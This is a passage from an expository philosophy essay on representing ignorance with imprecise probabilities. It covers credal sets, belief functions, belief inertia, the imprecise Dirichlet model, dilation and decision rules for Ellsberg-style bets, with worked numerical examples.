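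The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. Suppose each is reliable with probability 0.9. An agent might adopt a credal set containing one function that gives "the coin favours heads" a probability of 0.9 and another that gives it 0.1. The gap between the two probabilities is then 0.8. Under Dempster's rule, "the coin favours heads" and "the coin favours tails" each have a belief of about 0.47, and ignorance is only 0.05. The credal set's gap is mostly conflict between the witnesses, which Dempster's rule removes by normalisation.

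Walley tentatively suggested that the gap could measure how little evidence an agent has. But the gap can be wide even when evidence is not lacking, as with the conflicting witnesses. A known symmetry can also make it narrow without much evidence, as when someone guesses by tossing a fair coin.

Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, argues that a set of probability functions, pictured as a divided committee, represents conflicting evidence better than it represents no evidence. He suggests looking only at the set's lower and upper bounds. A lower probability of 0 then means that a proposition A has minimal support, and an upper probability of 1 means that there is no evidence against it. On this reading, the vacuous set means the same as the vacuous belief function. But ignoring the individual functions discards information that the bounds do not contain.

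### What the bounds leave out

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's bias towards heads is some number b strictly between 0 and 1. Its credal set contains one function for each value of b. That function assigns probability b to heads on the next toss and b² to heads on both of the next two tosses. Across the set, both propositions have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. But b is always greater than b², so every function makes heads on the next toss more probable than heads on both. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, observes that an agent can therefore be more confident of one proposition than of another although both have the same range. Both propositions also have the support pair (0, 0), which does not record this difference in confidence.

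Two different credal sets can have the same bounds for every proposition. Dorr's example has three mutually exclusive options, which could be the three suspects in the museum before anyone has testified. One agent's credal set contains every probability function. Another agent's set contains only those that give at least two suspects the same probability. For any x from 0 to 1, the restricted set includes a function that gives the guard x and the other two (1 − x)/2 each, and the same goes for the curator and the visitor. Both sets therefore give bounds of 0 and 1 to each suspect and to each pair of suspects. But only the unrestricted set contains the function that gives the guard 0.5, the curator 0.3 and the visitor 0.2. There is only one vacuous belief function for these suspects, so belief functions cannot distinguish the two agents.

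This extra detail also bears on the dispute between Norton and Eva. The vacuous set's bounds are 0 and 1 for every contingent proposition, just as Norton gives every contingent proposition the value I. But every function in the set gives "the British Isles" at least as high a probability as "Great Britain". Suppose the agent ranks B at least as high as A only if every function does. The result is Eva's ordering, in which B ranks at least as high as A only if A entails B, because otherwise some function in the set gives A a probability of 1 and B a probability of 0.

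Giang prefers to compare propositions by their bounds, because comparing them function by function makes some propositions that seem equally plausible incomparable. Eva considers this incomparability correct.

### Snow's comparison of single functions and sets

*Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief* (Snow, 2013) examines which models can represent an agent that starts out ignorant and forms opinions as evidence arrives. A single probability function cannot do this, because it ranks every pair of propositions before the agent has any evidence. The vacuous set ranks propositions only where logic requires it, but Snow calls the resulting ignorance "invincible" because only evidence that rules options out can add further rankings.

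Snow then considers smaller sets in which every option has some minimum probability. Suppose that the minimum is 0.1 for each of the three museum suspects. A detective finds a footprint that had a probability of 0.85 if the visitor is the thief and 0.1 if either employee is. The function that favours the guard most over the visitor starts with 0.8 for the guard and 0.1 for each of the others. Multiplying these by the probabilities of the footprint gives the following weights:

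| Proposition | Weight after the footprint |
|---|---|
| The guard did it | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| The curator did it | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| The visitor did it | 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 |
| An employee did it | 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09 |

Even this function ranks the visitor above the guard, so all the functions do. By the same reasoning, they all rank the visitor above the curator. But this function still ranks "an employee did it" above "the visitor did it", so the agent cannot conclude that the thief is more likely to be the visitor than an employee. Snow considers this a defect, because the footprint fits "an employee did it" no better than it fits "the guard did it". He shows that any single credal set that allows the agent to learn can produce such a case whenever there are three or more options.

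His solution is to use several credal sets, one for each option. In the guard's set, the guard has a probability of at least π, where π is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2, and the other suspects may have any probability. The agent accepts a ranking if all the functions in at least one set agree on it. To compare two propositions with no options in common, the agent needs only the option in each that best predicts the evidence. If one of these options gives the evidence at least (1 − π)/π times the probability that the other does, its proposition ranks higher. With π = 0.1, this ratio must be at least 9. The footprint's ratio is 8.5, so the visitor ranks above neither the guard nor "an employee". A ratio of 9.5 would put the visitor above both.

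This rule resembles possibility theory, where a disjunction is only as plausible as its most plausible part. It can lead to bold conclusions. Suppose there are 100 suspects, and the footprint is 9 times as probable if the visitor is the thief as if any other particular suspect is. The rule ranks the visitor above the other 99 combined, whereas if all 100 had started with equal probabilities, the visitor's would now be only about 8 percent. Snow sees this boldness as an advantage, because with a single set of the earlier kind the ratio would have to be at least 99 before any suspect could rank above the rest combined. But anyone who thinks a thief is more likely to be among 99 people than to be one particular person has a reason to reject Snow's requirement and keep the single set.

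### Norton's objections and Benétreau-Dupin's replies

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton objects that credal sets use additive probabilities to imitate a non-additive state of belief. He prefers to describe that state directly, with the single value I. Benétreau-Dupin reports a further objection from Norton, that ignorance "is not the maintaining of all possible beliefs at once" but the maintaining of none. Benétreau-Dupin replies that the agent has a single state of belief, made up of what all the functions in the set have in common, and does not hold the beliefs that each function represents. The functions in the vacuous set share no probability for a contingent proposition, so the agent holds none of those probabilities.

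Norton also has a more technical objection. He thinks total ignorance should stay the same when every proposition is swapped with its negation. Suppose a probability function gives the guard 0.5, the curator 0.3 and the visitor 0.2. The swap changes these values to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 2, so the result is not a probability function and cannot belong to any credal set. The same happens with other functions, because a proposition can never be more probable than one it entails, and swapping reverses this order.

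The objection does not apply to the vacuous bounds, which are 0 and 1 for both A and not-A. Norton accepts them as equivalent to I. He prefers them to the vacuous belief function because they distinguish a contingent proposition from a contradiction, whose upper probability is 0. Elkin also answers Norton by citing these bounds.

Benétreau-Dupin defends the sets themselves by proposing a weaker condition:

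- Norton's condition: for every function c in the set, the set contains a function c′ such that c′(A) = 1 − c(A) for every contingent A.
- Benétreau-Dupin's condition: for every function c in the set and every contingent A, the set contains a function c′ such that c′(A) = 1 − c(A).

Under the weaker condition, different propositions can have different mirror functions. If the set contains a function that gives the curator 0.3, it must also contain one that gives the curator 0.7, but the second function does not have to mirror the first one's probabilities for the guard and the visitor. The vacuous set meets this condition.

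An agent meets the weaker condition if it treats A and not-A alike, even if it has plenty of evidence. Benétreau-Dupin acknowledges that a set with the values 0.49 and 0.51 meets it, while one with 0.1 and 0.8 does not. The person who has watched a million tosses of a fair coin also meets it, since a credence of exactly 0.5 in A means a credence of 0.5 in not-A. A definition of ignorance would therefore also need a condition on how far apart the values are.

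Benétreau-Dupin also suggests dropping the swapping condition altogether, since Norton gives no compelling reason to impose it on theories that do not assign ignorance a single value. Another reason to drop it, seen in the code books, is that swapping reverses entailment, so an agent that knows logic can notice the change.

Credal sets can also reproduce Norton's view that a disjunction has no more support than its parts, if the agent compares propositions by interval dominance. This rule ranks B above A only if L(B) is greater than U(A), so with the vacuous bounds it ranks no contingent proposition above another. But Benétreau-Dupin concedes that the rule is too demanding for most inferences. The rule also discards the comparisons that make a credal set more informative than its bounds.

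### Rinard's urns

Rinard argues that a credence spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 is wrong even for an agent with no evidence. Suppose one marble is about to be drawn from each of two urns. The agent is certain that the urn called GREEN contains only green marbles, and she knows nothing about the colours in the other, MYSTERY. Her confidence in getting a green marble should clearly be higher for GREEN than for MYSTERY. On a common reading of credal sets, an agent is definitely more confident of A than of B only if every probability function in her set gives A a higher probability than B. Every function gives the marble from GREEN a probability of 1 of being green, so every function must give the marble from MYSTERY a probability below 1, and the range for MYSTERY cannot include 1.

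Rinard uses a third urn to argue against the response of excluding only the two endpoints, which would leave the lower and upper probabilities at 0 and 1. This urn, GREENEXCEPT, contains a million marbles, all green except for one white, so the credence that a marble from it will be green should be exactly 0.999999. The agent is nowhere near certain that a marble from MYSTERY will be green, so she should be more confident of getting a green marble from GREENEXCEPT. Every function must therefore give a green marble from MYSTERY a probability below 0.999999, which means the upper probability cannot be 1.

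Those who favour the full range often argue that an agent without evidence has no grounds for excluding any function. Rinard replies that a lack of evidence does constrain the agent, who should be far from certain. Excluding a function also does not rule out a possible composition of the urn. In a case from Joyce, a fair coin decides whether someone receives an urn with only blue balls or one with only red balls. The chance of drawing blue is then either 0 or 1, but the person's credence in blue should be exactly 0.5.

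Defenders of the full range can answer the comparison with GREEN by adopting the rule that produces Eva's ordering. This rule ranks GREEN above MYSTERY because every function gives the marble from GREEN at least as high a probability of being green as the marble from MYSTERY, and some give it a higher one. The rule also answers a similar argument by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, who holds that if Q entails P but P does not entail Q, every function should give P a higher probability than Q. But it does not help with GREENEXCEPT, because some functions in the full range give the marble from MYSTERY a probability above 0.999999 of being green.

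A more thorough reply is that the functions are not candidates for how confident the agent is. Rinard says the argument assumes they are, though she doubts that any other reading would save the full range. Dorr reports that Yoaav Isaacs, Alan Hájek and John Hawthorne, who defend imprecise credences, firmly reject the reading she uses. If lower probability instead measures support, the agent has support of 0.999999 for a green marble from GREENEXCEPT and 0 for one from MYSTERY. That agrees with Rinard's judgement about the urns, even though the upper probability for MYSTERY is 1. But the numbers then describe the agent's evidence, so something else has to determine the agent's confidence.

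Another option is to accept Rinard's conclusion and use a narrower range. Benétreau-Dupin prefers this near-ignorance to the vacuous set because it allows an agent to learn. But Rinard points out that any choice of endpoints would seem arbitrary. She suggests using an interval only to rule out credences that the agent definitely does not have. The range from 0.00001 to 0.99999 would then accurately describe the agent's attitude to MYSTERY, and so would the slightly narrower range from 0.000011 to 0.99998. Rinard conjectures that no formal description of belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible.

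## Can an agent that starts out ignorant learn?

Suppose an agent has no idea whether a patient has a certain disease, and then sees the result of a test. The test is positive for 90 percent of people with the disease and for 10 percent of people without it. Let H be "the patient has the disease", and let x be the agent's credence in H before the test. By Bayes' rule, its credence after a positive result is

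0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)) = 9x / (1 + 8x)

An agent with a single credence of 0.5 moves to 0.9. An agent with a vacuous credal set has functions for every x from 0 to 1 and updates each of them separately:

| Credence in H before the test | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one positive result | 0 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 1 |
| After three positive results | 0 | 0.422 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.9998 | 1 |

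One positive result raises every credence strictly between 0 and 1, but the new credences still cover the whole range. For any y from 0 to 1, the function that started at y/(9 − 8y) is now at y. The lower probability of H is therefore still 0 and the upper probability is still 1. Dropping the functions that start at exactly 0 or 1 makes no difference. More tests don't help either. Ten positive results multiply the odds of H by about 3.5 billion, but some functions started with odds of a trillion to one against it. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and only evidence that proves or refutes H can end it.

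Inertia is especially awkward for anyone who reads lower probabilities as support, because the agent would still have to say after ten positive results that nothing supports H. That reading was the defense of the vacuous set against Rinard's comparison of urns.

### A coin of unknown bias

The agent in this example at least knows how accurate the test is. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder discusses a case from Joyce in which an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias, so its evidence does not exclude any way of spreading probability over the possible biases. Suppose that 500 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads. The coin is very probably close to fair, but for every number strictly between 0 and 1, some probability function in the agent's credal set still gives heads that probability on the next toss. Joyce accepts this result, holding that an agent that knows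 nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the tosses should change its opinion.

For those who do not accept it, Joyce suggests excluding functions that rule out a whole range of biases in advance, along with functions whose credence in heads starts very close to 0 or 1. Vallinder proves that this is not enough. Suppose that every function must start with a credence in heads between 0.1 and 0.9. Beta(5100, 900) qualifies, since it starts at 5100/6000 = 0.85 and rules out no range of biases. After 500 heads and 500 tails it becomes Beta(5600, 1400), and its credence in heads is still 0.8, because its starting parameters have the same effect as 6,000 earlier tosses. With enough of these imaginary tosses, a function can end up anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so the agent's interval never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

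An agent with only one of these functions would learn slowly, but its credence would eventually approach the true bias. The credal set never converges on the true bias, because however many tosses the agent sees, some functions in the set need more. Vallinder adds that Joyce's theory requires the agent to include every stubborn function, whereas a theory of single credences at most permits the agent to adopt one.

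### Why the problem spreads

Vallinder argues that Joyce's coin is typical for anyone who shares Joyce's reason for using credal sets, which is that a single credence goes beyond the evidence. Such an agent's credal set should include every credence function compatible with its evidence and no others. Before the agent has any evidence, few principles exclude any function. The main candidate is David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which an agent that knows only that the chance of A is 0.3 should have a credence of 0.3 in A. But the principle leaves open how probable each possible chance is, so the initial credal set is vacuous about every contingent proposition.

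The agent could narrow its interval for A by learning the chance of A. But to work out that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5, it would have to know that the coin's size and the time of day make no difference. That takes a theory of physics. The agent started out vacuous about every such theory, and it remains so because observations do not entail physical theories. Deferring to an expert has two problems. An expert whose credences are more precise than the evidence warrants has made the mistake that Joyce wanted to avoid, and the agent has no way to become confident that anyone is an expert.

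Vallinder concludes that the agent's credence in any proposition covers the whole range from 0 to 1 unless its evidence entails the proposition or its negation. The agent can still judge that four heads in a row are more likely than five. But if a friend has eaten an extremely hot curry a few times in the past year, the agent cannot say whether the friend will probably eat one again tonight.

Vallinder admits that this is hardly surprising given such strong assumptions. The most questionable one is that the agent must include every compatible function. If it may leave some out, it can learn, but its conclusions then depend partly on which functions it chose to leave out. Joyce objected to single credences because they involve this kind of choice.

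### What Dempster's rule needs

Belief functions seem to avoid the problem. Suppose an agent starts with the vacuous belief function and receives evidence that assigns a mass of 0.8 to H and 0.2 to the whole frame. Dempster's rule immediately gives Bel(H) = 0.8, because the vacuous belief function is the rule's neutral element and leaves the evidence unchanged.

The two rules take different inputs, however. Bayes' rule takes the probability of the evidence if H is true and if H is false. Dempster's rule takes a mass function, which specifies how strongly the evidence supports H. To compare the rules, we need evidence that we can express in both forms. Suppose that the disease test uses paper strips, each of which works with probability 0.8, and that a broken strip is equally likely to show either result. A person with the disease then tests positive with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and a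 person without it with probability 0.1, as before. A positive result proves H if the strip works and proves nothing if it is broken, so H gets a mass of 0.8.

This calculation assumes that a strip that has shown a positive result is still 80 percent likely to work. According to Bayes' rule, the probability that it works is now

0.8x / (0.8x + 0.1)

which equals 0.8 only if x is 0.5. If the disease is rare, with x = 0.01, most positive results come from broken strips, and the probability that this one works is only 0.07. The vacuous credal set does not move because it includes functions on which the disease is as rare as we like. Dempster's rule avoids inertia by never letting the possible rarity of the disease count against the strip.

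The agent also needs a basis for the 0.8. If it had no idea how often the strips work, all the mass would stay on the frame and Bel(H) would stay at 0. So an agent that learns by Dempster's rule can start out ignorant about the patient, but it must already be well informed about the test. Similarly, in objection calculus, the agent learned something about flight from seeing a bird only because its objections already connected the two.

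### Near-ignorance

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues explain in *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* how a credal set can also combine ignorance about a question with opinions about how evidence bears on it. The agent's opinions about the coin's bias are not vacuous, but they are varied enough that the bounds on the probability of heads on the next toss are still 0 and 1.

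Their main example is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley proposed in 1996. Dirichlet distributions extend Beta distributions to more than two outcomes. If each trial is either a success or a failure, the credal set consists of the functions Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where s is a fixed positive number and t can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Each function starts with a credence of t in success. After h successes in n trials, its credence is

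(h + st) / (n + s)

Letting t approach 0 and 1 gives the bounds:

L = h / (n + s)

U = (h + s) / (n + s)

The agent reasons as if it had missed s earlier trials. The lower bound counts all of them as failures and the upper bound counts them all as successes. With s = 2, the bounds change as follows:

| Successes | L | U | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 out of 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
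| 7 out of 10 | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 1/6 |
| 70 out of 100 | 0.686 | 0.706 | 0.02 |
| 700 out of 1,000 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.002 |

The gap is s/(n + s), so it depends only on the number of trials. The agent's support pair starts at (0, 0), moves to (0.58, 0.25) after 7 successes in 10 trials, and gets closer to the sloping side of the triangle with each further trial.

In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) explains why this set can learn when others cannot. A set that included Beta functions with every value of s could not learn, even though each function in it could, because however much evidence came in, some functions would have s large enough to barely change. Putting an upper limit on s solves the problem. Excluding extreme values of t, as Joyce and others suggest, is neither necessary nor sufficient.

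Bradley does not think that an agent represented by the vacuous set ought to learn. The set includes a function that gives two heads a probability of 0.01, two tails 0.01, and each of the mixed results 0.49. On this function, the probability that the second toss lands heads is 0.5 at first but drops to 0.02 if the first toss lands heads. An agent that cannot exclude such functions has no view on whether one head makes another more or less likely. Bradley calls this complete ignorance and considers learning hopeless in that state. Someone who knows that all the tosses are of the same coin can exclude such functions, and is in a state of structured ignorance.

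The imprecise Dirichlet model also avoids a problem that undermined the principle of indifference, which is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. Suppose that 7 of the 10 marbles drawn from a bag were red. An agent who began with credence spread evenly over the possible mixtures of k colours now has a credence of (7 + 1)/(10 + k) that the next marble is red. That is 0.67 if the list is "red" and "not red", but 0.38 if it consists of the eleven basic colour words in English. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives bounds of 7/12 and 9/12 with either list. Bradley points out that no single probability function can be independent of the list in this way.

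### What justifies the choice of s?

The same 7 successes in 10 trials lead to very different conclusions depending on s:

| s | L | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

One argument for s = 2 is that the interval then always includes the credences an agent would reach from two common starting points, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5). Here those credences are 0.67 and 0.68. But this is a weak argument for someone who turned to credal sets because no single starting point seemed justified.

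Bradley suggests that s reflects an agent's attitude to epistemic risk, meaning its willingness to risk being wrong in order to reach a conclusion. For example, an agent might want ten successes in ten trials to give the next success a lower probability of at least 0.8. Then 10/(10 + s) must be at least 0.8, so s can be at most 2.5. The philosophers Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argue that those who reject arbitrary credences must include every function that fits the evidence and the principles of rationality, which would rule out such a limit on s. Bradley replies that attitudes to risk are not arbitrary, and that demanding the same caution from everyone would be too strict.

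But s does not only express caution. It also implies an opinion about the coin. Before any tosses, each function in the set gives "one head and one tail in the next two tosses" a probability of

2t(1 − t) · s/(s + 1)

With s = 2, this is never more than 1/3, so an agent that supposedly knows nothing about the coin is at least two-thirds confident that the first two tosses will match. As s gets closer to 0, the agent becomes almost certain that all the tosses will land the same way, which is why it learns so much from the first one. Two agents with different values of s disagree about how uniform the tosses will be, although neither has any evidence about this.

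### Imperfect observations

Piatti and colleagues apply the model to a population of healthy and diseased people. An agent knows nothing about what proportion has the disease and wants to predict whether the next person will have it. If the agent can find out for certain who has the disease, the model works as described. With s = 2, one confirmed case raises the lower probability for the next person from 0 to 1/3.

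They are particularly interested in latent variables, which an agent cannot observe directly, and here near-ignorance can fail. Suppose that the first person has only tested positive, on the test that is right 90 percent of the time. A function that starts at t now gives that person's disease a credence of p = 9t/(1 + 8t), and its credence that the next person has the disease is (p + 2t)/3. The table compares this with a confirmed case:

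| Initial credence t | Credence for the next person after a confirmed case | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.233 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

After the positive test, the credence still approaches 0 as t approaches 0, and 1 as t approaches 1, so the agent is as ignorant about the next person as it was before. If a function initially makes it almost certain that nobody has the disease, then on that function the positive test is probably an error, whereas a confirmed case could not be. More tests do not solve the problem, because any number of positive results could all be errors, and for a small enough t that remains the more probable explanation. Even a test that gave only one false positive in a million would leave the lower probability at 0.

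This is a serious limitation, since few real observations are infallible. The agent could learn from the test if t were restricted to the range from 0.01 to 0.99, but its initial bounds would then be 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0 and 1. It would no longer be near-ignorant, and it would need to justify those two numbers.

### Other remedies

Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes to rule out inertia directly, with a global constraint. A credal set satisfies a pointwise constraint whenever each function in it passes some test, such as giving heads a probability of 0.5. A global constraint applies to the set as a whole, just as a group of people may be able to lift a piano that none of them could lift alone. Joyce tried to secure learning by testing each function, but Vallinder showed that the tests fail, and Moss considers them unnecessary. Philosophers already say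 that an agent with a single credence function should not give probability 0 to anything that might be true, because rational agents are open-minded. Moss argues that, for the same reason, a rational agent should not have a credal set that relevant evidence can never narrow.

Bradley objects that limiting s is a pointwise constraint and is enough to make learning possible. The two positions are closer than they look, because only a specific limit is a pointwise constraint. We can check whether s is at most 2 for each function separately. But the requirement that s have some limit is global, because s is finite for every individual function and only an infinite set of functions can lack a limit. Moss's principle supports having a limit but does not determine what it should be.

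Evidentialists, who hold that beliefs should reflect only the evidence, therefore face a dilemma. If they include every function that the evidence allows, they cannot learn. If they exclude some, something other than evidence shapes their beliefs. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* argues that they can instead use the philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory, which takes its intervals directly from known frequencies.

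For example, suppose an agent knows that between 90 and 95 percent of swans are white. If a certain bird is known to be a swan, the agent's interval for "this bird is white" is [0.9, 0.95]. If the agent then learns that the bird is Australian and that only 1 to 5 percent of Australian swans are white, the more specific figure replaces the general one. An agent with no relevant statistics has the interval [0, 1], which cannot conflict with any other, so any narrower interval the agent finds replaces it. Someone who knows nothing about a Tarot deck except that 90 percent of its cards are Fools goes directly from [0, 1] to [0.9, 0.9] for "the next card is a Fool". Unlike an agent with a credal set, this person does not have to assume that the dealer picks the card at random.

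Kyburg's solution requires a less cautious way of reasoning, in which an agent can accept a general statistic once a sample makes it probable enough, although the sample does not prove it. The agent also no longer updates by Bayes' rule, so any argument that rational agents must do so counts against the theory. And it has to recompute each interval from all its evidence whenever it learns something new. For this reason, *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* suggests that even those who prefer Kyburg's theory could sometimes use credal sets as a simpler approximation.

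Another option is to keep credal sets but discard functions that gave the evidence a low probability. Vallinder considers a fixed threshold, but the order in which evidence arrives can then affect the result, and sometimes no functions remain. Bradley, in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, examines a version that keeps a function if the probability it gave the evidence is at least α times the highest probability any function gave it. In the disease example, a function that starts at x gives a positive result a probability of 0.1 + 0.8x, and the highest value is 0.9. If α is 0.5, only functions with x of at least 0.4375 are kept, and one positive test moves the agent's interval from [0, 1] to [0.875, 1]. If α is 0.2, the interval moves to [0.5, 1].

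This rule can cost an agent money. In an example that Bradley credits to Marco Cattaneo, a fair coin decides which of two lotteries the winning ticket comes from. Heads selects a fair lottery, and tails selects one about which the agent knows nothing. Suppose each has 100 tickets. The agent learns which number won but not which lottery it came from. With α = 0.1, the surviving functions all gave that number a probability of at least 0.09 in the unknown lottery, compared with 0.01 in the fair one. The agent's credence in heads therefore falls from 0.5 to below 0.1, whichever number wins. Before learning the number, the agent might pay 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, and afterward 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on tails. It would then lose 40 cents however the coin landed.

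Vallinder finds it more promising to let the agent have more confidence in some probability functions than in others. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent could be more confident that the probability of heads is between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it is above 0.6, even though no function has left the set. But if these degrees of confidence behave like probabilities, the proposal is close to the hierarchical models that Lassiter recommends instead of credal sets.

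### Dilation

Learning can also widen an agent's interval for a proposition. Philosophers call this dilation when it happens whatever the agent learns. In White's example, you have no idea whether a proposition p is true, but a friend knows. The friend takes a fair coin and writes "p" on one side and "not-p" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "p" showing.

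Each function in your credal set gives p some probability x and treats the toss as fair and independent of p. The coin shows "p" if it lands heads and p is true, or if it lands tails and p is false, so

P(shows "p") = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2

P(heads | shows "p") = (x/2) / (1/2) = x

If the coin had shown "not-p", the result would have been 1 − x:

| x | Heads before the toss | Heads if "p" shows | Heads if "not-p" shows |
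|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Before the toss, all the functions give heads a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, their values cover the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever side is showing, and you know in advance that this will happen. White appeals to a version of Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which says that if you know what attitude you will have after responding rationally to new evidence, you should have that attitude now. By that principle, you should be totally ignorant about the toss before it happens, even though you know the coin is fair. White takes this as a reason to reject credal sets. Someone with a single credence of 0.5 in p would keep a credence of 0.5 in heads throughout.

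Once the coin shows "p", however, it landed heads if and only if p is true. You must therefore have the same attitude to both, although before the toss you had a definite credence in heads and none in p. With a credal set, heads takes on the interval that p already had. Dempster's rule instead changes your attitude to p. Before the toss, heads and tails each have a mass of 1/2, and you have no evidence about p. When the coin shows "p", these masses move to "heads and p" and "tails and not-p". Belief in heads stays at 1/2, but belief in p and belief in not-p both rise from 0 to 1/2, so your ignorance about p falls from 1 to 0. The same would happen if the coin showed "not-p". Credal sets thus violate Pearl's sandwich principle for heads, and Dempster's rule violates it for p. It is hard to say which is worse, because the toss seems to give you no evidence about either heads or p.

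Moss replies to White that the principle needs a different form when an agent has a credal set. The interval for heads is the same whichever side shows, but the individual functions change differently. For the function with x = 0.9, the credence in heads rises to 0.9 if "p" shows and falls to 0.1 if "not-p" shows, which still averages 0.5. Moss therefore proposes that your present credences, conditional on having a particular credal set later, should match that whole set. You already meet this requirement, since your present credence in heads, conditional on "p" showing, ranges from 0 to 1. Schoenfield and Topey worry that such a principle would rarely apply, because people hardly ever know their entire future state of belief. Moss answers that it still constrains what you should believe conditional on each possible future state, even if you don't know which one you will be in.

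Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that the problem also arises without credal sets. Their version uses two coins, a fair one with heads and tails and one of unknown bias with a black side and a grey side. The agent has no numerical credences and only compares how likely propositions are. It considers heads and tails equally likely, and it does not compare black with grey. After both tosses, it learns that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the other landed black. To compare heads with tails, it must now compare "heads and black" with "tails and grey". Heads and tails were equally likely, so this amounts to comparing black with grey, which the agent has no basis for doing. It therefore loses its opinion that heads and tails are equally likely.

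Eva and Stern show that this follows from weak assumptions about rational comparisons, so replacing credal sets with Eva's ordering would not prevent it. The agent could keep its opinion about the fair coin by judging black and grey equally likely from the start, as White would advise, but it would then treat the unknown coin just like the fair one.

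## How should an agent act on a question it is ignorant about?

People often have to act on a question before they can learn much about it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain coin lands heads. Someone who has watched a million tosses of the coin, half of them heads, should value the ticket at about 50 cents. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also settle on 50 cents, having no reason to favour either side. But this person might prefer a ticket on the well-tested coin, whichever side the tickets pay on. A single probability function cannot explain that preference, because it would have to give both heads and tails a probability below 1/2 on the unknown coin.

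### Ellsberg's urn

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four bets on the next marble from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. If each bet pays $90, the expected values are as follows:

| Bet | Wins on | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | $30 | $30 |
| II | blue | $0 | $60 |
| III | red or yellow | $30 | $90 |
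| IV | blue or yellow | $60 | $60 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. The first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r. No probability function can satisfy both inequalities.

Many people prefer bet I to II and bet IV to III, and a belief function can represent both preferences. It assigns a mass of 1/3 to red and 2/3 to the set {blue, yellow}, based on the evidence. A bet's lowest expected value is the sum of each mass times the worst payoff in its set. Bet III pays $90 on red, but the worst payoff in {blue, yellow} is $0, so its lowest expected value is 1/3 × $90 = $30. Bet IV pays $90 on both blue and yellow, so its lowest expected value is 2/3 × $90 = $60. An agent that ranks bets by their lowest expected value has both preferences.

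But this rule also ranks bets I and III equally, even though bet III wins whenever bet I does and also wins on yellow. An agent could avoid this by using the highest expected value to break ties.

The experiments do not show that people's beliefs have this form. Some studies have found that the pattern is rarer than researchers usually assume. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that people who show it are applying a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers a bet probably has some advantage. Someone with a single probability function could make the same choices because they suspect the odds are rigged.

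### Buying and selling prices

On the traditional betting interpretation, an agent's credence in A is the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Walley uses two prices instead. The lower probability of A is the highest price at which the agent would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which it would sell. Both prices are about 33 cents for red, but for blue the agent would pay nothing for the ticket and would want at least 67 cents to sell one. If A has the vacuous bounds of 0 and 1, the agent will not buy or sell at any price strictly between $0 and $1.

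Lacking a preference between a ticket on heads and one on tails is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent will choose heads if its prize goes up by a cent, but an agent with vacuous beliefs about the coin will still have no preference, because the extra cent is tiny compared with the range of values each ticket could have.

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that agents like this would be paralysed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that being able to represent a lack of preference is one of the reasons for using credal sets. That answers the objection when the agent can decline to bet, but sometimes it has to choose. Suppose that it must take a $1 ticket on heads, a $1 ticket on tails or 40 cents in cash, and knows nothing about the coin. The main rules permit different choices:

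| Rule | Permitted choices |
|---|---|
| Use a single credence of 0.5 | either ticket |
| Choose the highest lowest expected value | the cash |
| Choose an option that is best on at least one probability function | either ticket |
| Avoid an option only if some other option is better on every function | any of the three |

The third rule is the core of a theory by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who adds conditions that depend on the agent's values. The rule excludes the cash because every function gives at least one of the two outcomes, heads or tails, a probability of at least 1/2, which makes the ticket on that outcome worth at least 50 cents. The fourth rule, called maximality, permits the cash because each ticket is worth 40 cents or less on at least one function.

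If the agent can toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take, all four rules exclude the cash. The toss gives the agent an even chance of winning, whatever the bias of the unknown coin, so its expected value is 50 cents under every probability function.

### Gains and losses without numbers

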